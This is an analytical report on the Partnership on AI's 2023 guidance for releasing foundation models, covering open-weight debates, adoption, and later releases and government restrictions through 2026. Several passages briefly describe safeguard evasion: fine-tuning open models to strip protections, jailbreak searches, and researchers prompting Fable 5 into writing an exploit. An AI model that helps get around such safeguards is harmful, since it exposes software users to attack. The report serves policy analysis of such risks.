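The main argument for caution is that providers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Srikumar and colleagues write that people can fine-tune an open model to get around its protections and run it on fairly cheap hardware, where nobody monitors them. The provider can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone install it. Srikumar and colleagues also pass on a suggestion that open models should meet a higher bar in evaluations than proprietary ones, because providers can do less about problems after release.

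The Partnership on AI added in its response to NTIA that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly in frontier models, so there are more "unknown unknowns". Closed models can also be misused, since people can often bypass their safeguards with prompts, but their providers can at least respond.

Both sides agreed about some harms. In April 2024, the Partnership on AI wrote that research had not yet found that open models significantly increased safety risks compared with closed ones, but that open models might make it easier to produce sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. Bommasani and colleagues considered these harms better documented than the other harms. They also pointed out that the image generators responsible need far less computing power than large language models, so restrictions aimed at the largest models would not cover these generators.

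The Partnership's categories have the same problem, because its strongest advice against open release does not cover the models with the clearest record of harm. It lists image generators as advanced models, which providers may release openly under conditions, and advises delaying open release only for frontier models, whose harms are more speculative. This is defensible if the speculative harms are much larger and harder to reverse.

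The main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. In its response to NTIA, the Partnership said that the government should single out open models for restriction only where the best available evidence shows that this is necessary and proportionate. It had also endorsed an open letter in defence of AI openness, led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology. On this view, people who want a restriction must show that open release adds risk. Under the frontier advice, by contrast, the provider withholds the weights until somebody demonstrates adequate safeguards.

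The Partnership considered the two positions consistent. It argued that frontier models present particular safety challenges and that its advice matches precautions to risk. Voluntary advice can also be more cautious than a government restriction, because a provider with good reasons may depart from it. Even so, a provider who dislikes the advice can cite the response and ask for evidence of marginal risk, and for a brand-new model there will usually be very little.

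By the summer, the Partnership's leadership was emphasising openness. In *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source* (2024), its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, and Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, argued that AI is "too important to be developed in secret" and must be built in the open. They cited an estimate that businesses and others get more than $8 trillion of value from open-source software. They wrote the article two weeks after NTIA recommended that the government keep supporting open AI and gather information for future decisions.

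The article doesn't mention staged release or the advice on frontier models. Its economic evidence is mostly about ordinary software, which has a different balance of benefits and risks. A chief executive's article does not amend the guidance, but a provider looking for the Partnership's opinion on open models in August 2024 would have found rather different answers in the article and the guidance.

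### Responsibility beyond the provider

At the April workshop, the Partnership on AI asked how to reduce harm from open models without making them less accessible. It wanted participants to look beyond the provider's decision to release a model and consider what everyone else could do afterwards.

The result was the July 2024 report on the value chain, the set of organisations that take a model from training to everyday use. Srikumar and colleagues describe 15 measures: ten to prevent misuse, two to detect it and three to respond to it. They assign each measure to one or more primary actors and sometimes add secondary actors to support it.

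| Actor | Role | Example | Measures with primary responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Train models and distribute the weights | Meta, with Llama 3 | 12 |
| Application developers | Build models into products | Midjourney | 6 |
| Hosting services | Offer models for download or online use | Hugging Face | 5 |
| Model adapters | Fine-tune models for particular purposes | LMSYS, with Vicuna | 1 |

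The numbers add up to more than 15 because several measures have more than one primary actor. The report spread responsibility but took little of it away from providers. They are primary actors for every measure except moderating hosted models, adding protections for a specific use and penalising people who break the rules, and they are the only primary actor for staged release.

Sexual images made without consent are an example of how the work could be divided. A provider can remove harmful material from the training data, and both the provider and anyone who adapts the model can add filters. A hosting service can take down models tailored to produce such images. An application developer can detect the images and let users report them, and social networks can then limit how far they spread. No single measure has to work perfectly, which matters because a person with the weights can skip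 several of them.

Hosting services probably have the most useful new role, since many people find models through them. A service could moderate models after upload or review their documentation beforehand. Srikumar and colleagues warn that prior review is difficult for developers who change their models frequently, and that it might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. Enforcement depends on user accounts, so a service can control people who upload models better than people who download them.

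Licences can be hard to enforce, because usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce one, and the provider may lack funding for the legal work. Restrictive terms also conflict with the open-source tradition of allowing any use. Srikumar and colleagues think such terms could push developers towards less restricted models, and so reduce investment in the safest ones.

Application developers and adapters can make a legitimate product much safer, but they can do little about someone who builds a harmful tool on purpose. The Partnership on AI had similarly said that measures against election deepfakes have obvious limits when they rely on "good actors". It still thought these measures worthwhile because they add friction and slow the spread of harmful material.

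GitHub welcomed the report in *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), arguing that policymakers often understand models behind an interface better than they understand open collaborations. GitHub is one of the hosting services in the report, so it had an interest in how the Partnership described these services' duties. According to the Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report*, NTIA cited the Partnership's work in its report on open models.

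### Did the advice on frontier models change?

The Partnership kept the advice in 2024 but described it in several ways. In its response to NTIA, it said that providers should not openly release frontier models without first probing for risks and assessing how well their precautions work. This is clearer than the original because it names two tasks a provider must finish, but the Partnership still did not specify what happens if the results are bad.

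In July, Srikumar and colleagues repeated the original wording but tied it to models that show self-learning beyond that of current AI or can act directly in the real world. The 2023 advice covered every frontier model, including one that qualified only because it was far more capable than its rivals. Read literally, the July version would let a provider publish the weights of an extremely capable model right away if the model neither taught itself nor acted through an application.

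That was probably not the intention. Elsewhere in the report, Srikumar and colleagues say that staged release may be valuable for models with significant advances in capability, and that the criteria were still under debate. They suggest widening access from trusted partners to researchers and then to the public, based on evidence at each stage. They also describe an option in which a provider withholds the weights but shares other components, such as the training data or evaluation tools, so that researchers can look for biases and weaknesses. But they acknowledge that the weights could leak even from a restricted release.

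The Partnership on AI published three checklists in November 2024, one each for advanced models with open weights, frontier models in restricted release, and frontier models that stay inside a company. It did not write one for frontier models with open weights. A provider planning such a release would have to look in the checklist for advanced models, where the July wording appears under staged release.

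That checklist also weakened some of the conditions for advanced models. The 2023 list made a licence against harmful uses a baseline practice, but in the new version providers "can" publish one. They also "can" build safety features into the model and "should" invest in research on making them hard to remove. The new wording reflects more accurately what was technically possible, but it leaves providers without a clear minimum.

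The 15 measures also omit the guideline on risk management, which includes the instruction to decide when a model should not be released. The Partnership on AI kept that instruction in its checklists for restricted releases and for frontier models used inside a company, so it is missing only from the checklist for open releases, which are the hardest to undo. In July 2026, the website still had the instruction and the original three sentences on frontier models.

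## Who endorsed the 2023 guidance and who adopted it

People from most of the leading AI developers helped write the 2023 guidance, and several executives praised it. But no company appears to have publicly committed to following it, and the Partnership on AI has since measured adoption of only a small part of its recommendations. Helping to write the guidance, praising it and adopting it are easy to confuse because the same company names keep coming up.

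### Who helped write it

The Partnership on AI worked on the guidance with people from more than 40 institutions. Madhulika Srikumar, the Partnership's lead for AI safety, ran the project, which formally began in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted. The Partnership names 15 members of the working group. Eight worked for companies, one each from Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five came from research and policy organisations, such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, and two were on the Partnership's staff.

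The Partnership tells readers, as it did in 2021, not to take the text as the view of the contributors or their organisations. A company's AI policy staff can take part in workshops without having any say over what the company releases, so the list of contributors doesn't show that Meta, for example, accepted the advice to delay open releases of frontier models.

The list is still good evidence that these companies knew about the guidance and had a chance to object to it. Their later behaviour is harder to interpret, because the Partnership wanted model providers to share good practices they had already developed internally. A company that arranges external red teaming today may be following the guidance, or the guidance may recommend it partly because companies were already doing it.

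### What the supporters said

The Partnership on AI's website quotes ten people under the heading "Supporters". All ten had a role at the Partnership: six were current or former board members, two sat on the steering committee for safety-critical AI, and two belonged to the working group.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research and vice-chair of the Partnership's board, was probably the most enthusiastic endorser. She called the guidance "one of the most comprehensive, nuanced and inclusive frameworks" for building and deploying models openly. She also praised the Partnership for bringing people together while companies like Meta worked out their approach to open and closed releases. She didn't mention the advice on frontier models, the part most likely to restrict Meta.

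Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, called the guidance unique in its depth and scope. Reena Jana of Google said the Partnership was taking "timely, concrete steps" towards shared frameworks. In her statement, Francesca Rossi of IBM urged the policymakers who were about to meet in Britain to include more voices in their discussions.

People from civil society also supported the voluntary guidance. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union called it a critical contribution to public discussion, but she began by saying that updated regulation was urgently needed. Wafa Ben-Hassine of the Omidyar Network mostly praised the process, which she found collaborative and diverse. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thought the initiative could speed up the development of best practices.

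None of the ten said their employer would follow the guidelines. Eight of the statements also appeared in the Partnership on AI's launch announcement, so those eight people were praising a draft on the day it went out for public comment. None of the ten is from OpenAI or Anthropic, although both companies had someone in the working group.

Board members have an obvious reason to speak well of their organisation's work, so their praise is weak evidence of what their companies intended to do. It may still have had some value, because Meta would have found it a little awkward to dismiss the guidance as uninformed after one of its vice-presidents had called it comprehensive and nuanced.

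### The search for a company that committed to it

Neither the guidance's website nor the Partnership on AI's launch announcement lists a company that has announced it will follow the guidelines, listed the ones it accepts, or cited them in its safety framework or in a model card (the document that describes a model when it is released). Two web searches for the guidance's title, one of which added the terms "model card" and "safety framework", returned no developer document that cites it.

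These searches could have missed something, because they did not include opening each developer's model cards, safety frameworks and policies, and a search engine may not find a citation deep inside a long document. But a company that wanted credit for adopting the guidance would probably have made its commitment easy to find.

The Partnership may be partly responsible for the lack of commitments. It presented the guidance as voluntary and invited organisations to help shape it, but does not seem to have offered them anything to sign, so it is hard to tell whether companies declined to commit or were never asked.

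Some companies may also use the guidance without telling anyone. A product team could generate the list for its model, notice that it had no channel for reporting incidents, and set one up before launch. Outsiders would have no way of knowing that the guidance had helped.

### The case examples that did not appear

When the Partnership on AI launched the guidance, it promised to bring together a group that would apply it through "yearly case examples or analysis via a public reporting process", and to share what the group learned about challenges and trade-offs.

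Three years later, the Partnership on AI does not appear to have published any case examples or public reports from developers. In August 2026, its archive for this work had six posts, the latest from November 2024, and none was of either kind. The closest in subject was probably a post about a workshop on AI safety in practice, which the Partnership held with MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI systems.

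The Partnership did better on some of its other promises. It said it would explore how to share responsibility along the value chain, and did so in its July 2024 report. It also offered help with putting the guidelines into practice, which the November 2024 checklists provide to some extent. It had expected to update the guidance in spring 2024, but instead published the report and the checklists and left the original lists on the website.

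Even one candid case example would have been useful. If Meta had explained how it classified a Llama model, other providers would have learned how to interpret the ambiguous questions about frontier models. Meta would also have had to say publicly whether it thought the advice to start with restricted access applied to it.

In July 2026, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a broader reporting scheme, the Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will document what they are doing to make AI trustworthy. An annual report will assess these records. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said. "What it lacks is proof." The public will get access to the hub in spring 2027. The Partnership did not mention the 2023 guidance in the announcement, so it is unclear whether developers will report on their release decisions.

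### The synthetic media framework

The Partnership already had a working model for public reporting when it launched the guidance. In February 2023 it had published a framework on synthetic media, which is audio, images or video generated or modified, usually with AI. The framework covers consent and disclosure, for example through labels and watermarks, and applies to companies that build the tools and people who create or distribute the media.

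Individuals supported the 2023 guidance, whereas *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* lists organisations as supporters. Each organisation agreed to join a community of practice, attend one or two meetings in 2023, and contribute a yearly case example or analysis of how the synthetic media framework applied to its work. The Partnership told readers to think of the framework as a constitution rather than a set of laws, and said it would not audit or certify anyone.

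Some supporters publicly announced that they had joined the framework. Truepic (2023), a company that helps people verify where images come from, did so in September, writing that it and other companies, including Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft, were committing to develop, create, share and identify synthetic media responsibly. No similar announcement has turned up for the guidance on foundation models.

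| Evidence of support | 2023 guidance on foundation models | Synthetic media framework |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to develop it | People from more than 40 institutions | More than 50 organisations |
| Praised it | Ten individuals, all with a role at the Partnership | All ten launch partners, among others |
| Committed to it | No organisation listed | 18 organisations |
| Published an account of applying it | None found | 18 case studies from supporters |

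The Partnership published the first case studies in March 2024, from the ten launch partners, including OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC, and added one of its own. It published case studies from five more supporters in November 2024 and from the last three, including Google, in 2025. Each supporter produced one case study over about two years, although they had originally agreed to produce one a year.

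The supporters also had some freedom over what to reveal. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study* (2024), a template for supporters, requires background information including the organisation's size, its role in the case and its objectives. It only suggests a question about internal or external tensions over the organisation's policy, although the answer would often be the most interesting part.

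The BBC used AI face-swapping to hide the identity of interviewees. CBC News in Canada considered using AI to protect a source in a similar way but decided against it, because it could not guarantee that the software would meet its standards. Both public broadcasters supported the same framework. They may both have been right, since their stories and software differed, but their different decisions suggest that the framework leaves a lot to the judgment of the people using it.

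The best evidence that the framework changed a decision comes from D-ID, an AI video company. It made videos in which murdered victims of domestic violence, who could not give consent, appeared to speak. In Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, a D-ID manager says the framework guided the company to consult the victims' families, experts on domestic violence and a law firm. Adobe, by contrast, said that the framework "aligns with our ongoing commitment" to responsible AI, which suggests that Adobe might have done much the same without the framework.

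All of these are the organisations' own accounts, and a company that has to describe one challenge will probably choose one it handled fairly well. Leibowicz and Cardona (2025), in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, drew recommendations from the 18 cases but acknowledged that they were a limited sample. They advised organisations to publish regular compliance reports and to consider third-party verification for high-stakes applications, neither of which the framework required.

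Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all supported the Partnership's framework and submitted case studies. They might have been less willing to do this for the guidance on foundation models, because labeling an AI-generated image is usually a small burden for a company, while withholding a model's weights can change its whole business strategy. But the Partnership could have asked for similar case studies on release decisions without requiring any company to withhold anything.

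### What providers document after release

In 2025, the Partnership examined how developers document the effects of their models after release, a small part of the 2023 guidance. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya, covers four practices: sharing information on how people use a model, supporting research on its effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback.

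Pratt and Tanjaya developed the study through a workshop and a working group of 18 organisations, then broke the four practices into 18 specific processes. They reviewed public documents from 12 providers as of November 2024. Seven offered open models, including Meta, Mistral and IBM, and five offered restricted ones, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They also asked each provider to check the findings and add information, but got no response from Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI or Stability AI.

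They rated 17 of the processes by how many providers had adopted them. The remaining process, surveying downstream users, did not depend mainly on model providers.

| Level of adoption | Providers (out of 12) | Processes at this level | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | Creating tools to share activity logs with trusted outsiders; systematically reporting incidents to a third party |
| Low | 1–3, or only partial adoption | 8 | Publishing usage statistics; reporting environmental effects; summarising incidents and violations |
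| Medium | 4–6 | 4 | Monitoring for incidents and violations; disclosing researchers' access |
| High | 7–12 | 2 | Explaining how users can give feedback; disclosing commitments to fund research on societal effects |

Providers were more likely to collect information than to share it. For example, several monitored their models for misuse, but few published even a summary of what they found. Pratt and Tanjaya saw significant progress only where companies had a business reason to adopt a practice, such as collecting user feedback that could help train their models. They also found little adoption among providers of open models.

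The ratings are fairly rough. Pratt and Tanjaya recorded whether a provider had a process, not how well it worked, so a company with a good system for detecting misuse would get the same rating as one with a poor system. They also relied on public documents, which could make a secretive company look less active than it was. This matters less for a study of transparency, because information a company keeps to itself does not help the public.

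The study also can't show whether the 2023 guidance made a difference. Pratt and Tanjaya built on its guidelines for transparency reports and societal impact, but they measured what providers were doing, not why. Their main example of good usage reporting was Anthropic, which has published analyses of how people use Claude. Someone from Anthropic had helped write the guidance, but the company also had its own reasons to study its users.

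The study did not assess most of the guidelines that apply before release, such as those on red teaming, external evaluation and safeguards. It also did not assess whether a provider had restricted access to a model at first or had written rules on when not to release one. A developer could therefore have done well in the study even if it had published a frontier model's weights on the day the model launched.

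Partnership on AI's follow-up, the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Smith (2026) writes in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that it covered 13 providers and 19 processes. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek were new to the list, and BigCode and Inflection were no longer on it.

The Partnership on AI found that the leading organisations had made significant progress on sharing usage information since 2025 and moderate progress on the other three practices. Other providers had made only limited progress on reporting incidents and violations. One of the Partnership's two summary tables lists their progress on sharing usage information as limited, and the other lists it as moderate.

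The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. Providers also report child sexual abuse material, but the public still doesn't know how common most other kinds of harm are. This is a problem for the Partnership's advice on frontier models, because outsiders can't judge whether a model is ready for an open release if its provider doesn't publish what it learns about misuse while access is restricted.

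Outside researchers have found a similar lack of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of how much developers disclose, found that the use and impact of models after deployment was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers had added new indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

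### Use by public bodies

Government agencies and international organisations have taken some notice of the Partnership's work, but this does not mean they have adopted the guidance. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the guidance in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but states that it does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. The OECD invites people who have used a tool to submit an example, and the entry for the guidance has none.

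The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has cited the 2025 study of what companies document, but this does not mean that it recommends the Partnership on AI's advice on releasing models. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite Pratt and Tanjaya among several works that analyse how organisations monitor AI after deployment, and they thank Jacob Pratt for reviewing drafts. The Partnership's report on 2025 also mentions a NIST citation, again of the study rather than the guidance.

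The Partnership had a more direct chance to influence policy in the European Union. In November 2024, while independent experts were drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI, it published three lessons for the EU's AI Office, drawn from its guidance. It suggested that the drafters expect to revise the code, tailor its measures to different models and types of release, and consider the companies that adapt, host and build on models as well as those that provide them.

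The EU published the finished code on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. According to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, the Partnership was one of nearly 1,000 stakeholders that helped develop it. With so many contributors, taking part is not much evidence of influence, and other organisations could easily have made the same three suggestions.

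The influence also went the other way. In their 2025 study, Pratt and Tanjaya advised policymakers outside the EU to consult a draft of the EU code on how to monitor models and document their effects.

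## What developers released and withheld after 2023

No company appears to have publicly promised to follow the Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance, but companies could still act as it recommended. Seven releases between July 2024 and November 2026 offer a reasonable test of whether they did. The table compares who developed each model, how new it was, how the developer first offered access and who set the terms. A model counts as frontier only if it was a significant advance on what people could already use.

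| Release | Developer's tie to the Partnership | Likely class | First access | Who set the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Partner | Advanced | Public weights | Meta |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | None known | Advanced | Public weights | DeepSeek |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Partner | Advanced | Public weights | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not a partner, but staff helped with the guidance | Frontier | Selected organisations | Anthropic |
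| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Not a partner, but staff helped with the guidance | Frontier | Public service for Fable, selected organisations for Mythos | Anthropic, then the US government |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Partner | Probably frontier | About 20 organisations | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | None known | Advanced | Public weights | Moonshot AI |

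### Three open releases

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general ability 71 days earlier. Llama therefore belonged in the advanced class, where the Partnership had already placed its predecessors, and the advice to delay open releases of frontier models did not apply.

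Meta did some of what the Partnership recommends for advanced models. Its licence bans a list of harmful uses, and it offered a separate filter model, Llama Guard, for developers to run alongside Llama. But anyone with the weights can leave the filter out, so it is not the hard-to-remove protection recommended in the 2023 list. When Meta released two smaller Llama 3 models in April, it could not have released the largest one because that model was still in training. The sequence therefore resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 only a little.

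DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published R1 in January 2025, when it was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. The advanced class seems to fit R1 best, since a closed model had already reached the same level. But its class is slightly less clear because DeepSeek trained it largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A cautious reader might count this as the "self-learning" that the Partnership asks about. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use and so falls short of the Partnership's 2023 baseline of a licence that prohibits harmful uses.

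OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. OpenAI prepared for this release more carefully than the Partnership's baseline requires. It trained the larger model further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might after downloading it. OpenAI found that even this version did not reach the capability level that its safety policy classes as "high". This version was also weaker than OpenAI's best closed model at the time, and added little to what people could do with other open models.

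This is close to the Partnership's baseline practice of trying to undo a model's safety features before an open release. But OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no list of forbidden uses. OpenAI had therefore taken a demanding step on the Partnership's 2023 list and skipped one of the easiest, which would be odd if it were working through that list.

### Mythos Preview

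Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a much larger advance. In testing, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives this as the main reason for not making the model generally available. The same skill helps both defenders, who repair software, and attackers, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start.

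Anthropic widened access to the model in steps. Before letting its own staff use an early version widely, it spent 24 hours testing whether the model might damage internal systems, a check it had never done before. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for defensive cybersecurity.

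This closely resembles the "responsible iteration" that the Partnership recommends for frontier models. It was stricter than what the Partnership calls a restricted release, which would have let Anthropic sell access to the general public.

Anthropic itself decided to withhold the model. Government bodies and other outside groups tested it, and Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment. But Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision was not based on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's detailed rules on dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, it had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It withheld the model because of its judgment about one particular danger, though its written rules did not require it to. This was the most prominent case of a developer withholding a model since GPT-2.

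In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it hoped eventually to offer models of this kind to all its users, but first needed better safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a less risky model. This is similar to the Partnership's condition of adequate safeguards, except that Anthropic was discussing a hosted service and never proposed to publish the weights.

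### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough and released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, was for the organisations in Project Glasswing.

The main difference was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, an older, weaker model answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and had not found one. Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short period of testing.

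The evidence was fairly detailed by the standards of the industry, and Anthropic disclosed the unfavourable part. But it concerned a model on Anthropic's own servers, where the company could run the classifiers and keep 30 days of traffic to study attacks, so it would not justify publishing the weights. Anthropic also built a classifier to block distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another, partly because it worried that the resulting copies could reach the public without proper safeguards.

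Fable 5 was available for three days. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

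The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had persuaded Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's family of open models. This is an argument about marginal risk, the kind Bommasani and colleagues had made in defence of open models in 2023.

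Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check it. The tests showed that this jailbreak was minor. They could not rule out a worse one, and Anthropic expected somebody to find one eventually.

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The Commerce Department then let the company offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, though Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organisations.

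Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order "entirely arbitrary" because the government had used no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what is too dangerous to release. Anthropic made a similar complaint, though it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law. Unlike the Partnership's guidance, the order had legal force, but the criticism is hard to dismiss because developers could not have learned from the order how to avoid another one.

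### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 widely in late June. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners instead. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and a preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

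In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and did not want such arrangements to become the long-term default. It argued that they keep the best tools from users and the people who defend computer systems. It also described its safeguards, which included training the model to refuse, checking answers as the model wrote them, and reviewing suspicious accounts. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

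The flagship version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. The company still thought a phased release was sensible, because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. But the first phase was much narrower than OpenAI wanted.

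The preview was also short. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, with OpenAI's technical staff on hand in Washington. OpenAI then announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company permission to release the model. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing.

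Several analysts think the United States now has a licensing system anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to one, though no single step created it, because a company that had just watched Anthropic lose its best product would find it hard to refuse a request. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. Its writer had argued when President Trump signed the order that the testing programme would be voluntary only in name.

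Both descriptions can be accurate. No law required OpenAI to wait, and it probably could have launched the model to everyone on 26 June. But two weeks earlier, the government had shown that it could take a rival's model off the market in an evening. The administration reportedly finished a framework for such cases in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published in Lawfare that October, that this left people unsure which models the framework covers.

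The Trump administration's AI framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The same summer, the US government considered banning open weights but decided against it, according to Mozilla. It was therefore intervening in hosted releases, which a provider can monitor and withdraw, but not in open releases, which nobody can reverse. The Partnership places nearly the opposite emphasis, recommending the most caution before open releases and fairly little before hosted ones.

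The government's choice has practical reasons. It can order Anthropic to switch off a service, but it has much less authority over a laboratory in Beijing, and no order can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of their weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

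### How far behind open models are

The value of withholding a model depends partly on how soon someone else publishes the weights of an equally good one. Raschka's figures give an estimate of that delay. They are based on scores from an index that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed to compare models over several years.

| Open model | Days behind when its weights came out |
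|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The strongest open model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, led the American open models with 323, about six months behind the closed models.

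The lead among open models changes quickly. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reported in September that the top open model in the world came from Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, and that it outscored some closed models from xAI and Google. Open models' lag behind the best closed models seems steadier. In its September edition, Mozilla used METR's data on how long a task AI models can complete to estimate the lag at about 4.4 months, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

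Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that the public could use, which excludes Mythos Preview, for example. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap is probably longer when measured against the best model that any laboratory has.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of the problem with defining frontier models by the state of the art. It only matched a model whose weights were private, so the advice on frontier models would not apply to it unless its developer also let it act in the real world. But it was probably more capable than any model that people outside the closed laboratories had been able to download before.

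These figures give a rough estimate of what the restrictions on Fable 5 achieved. Ergo matched the score Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeded it. So by 4 November at the latest, less than five months after the government took Fable 5 off the market, anyone could download a model with a better overall score. Amazon developed Ergo, and its researchers had written the report that led to the government's order.

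An index of general ability does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into computers as well as Mythos 5 can. Mozilla also notes that one Artificial Analysis index tests Fable 5 as customers receive it, with a weaker model answering some requests, so the underlying model may be better than its score suggests. The gap in hacking ability could be considerably wider than five months, though it could also be narrower.

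The guests at the Partnership's 2019 dinner appear to have been roughly right about how long a delay would last. Project Glasswing made decent use of the time by giving the maintainers of important software some months to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. A delay without such a plan would have been much less useful.

### Did the guidance influence any of these decisions?

Much of this conduct fits the Partnership's advice. None of the four open models in the first table was clearly ahead of the closed models when its developer published the weights, and the developers of the three most advanced models kept their weights private. If the frontier class includes only models clearly ahead of existing closed ones, every one of these releases was consistent with the central recommendation.

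Developers' compliance with the guidance looks worse if "frontier" covers every model that can act through its provider's own software, as a literal reading of the 2023 text suggests. Developers now routinely publish weights for models that can run commands and use other software. Any claim that companies complied therefore depends a good deal on how one interprets "frontier", and someone who already knows what the companies did can choose the interpretation that favors them.

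Even if every release had followed the guidance, that would not show that the guidance was the cause. Companies at the front of the field earn money by selling access to their models, and publishing the weights would let competitors sell the same thing. Companies that are behind have more to gain from openness, because it attracts users and developers who might otherwise choose the leader. These incentives alone would produce the pattern in the table, where the best models are closed and slightly weaker ones are open. OpenAI was already keeping GPT-4's weights private before the Partnership published the guidance.

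Companies may also have influenced the guidance, since the Partnership drew on practices they already used. If Anthropic released models cautiously in 2026, it may be because it was already cautious in 2023 and shared its views with the Partnership. The guidance and Anthropic's conduct would then resemble each other because both reflected that earlier caution.

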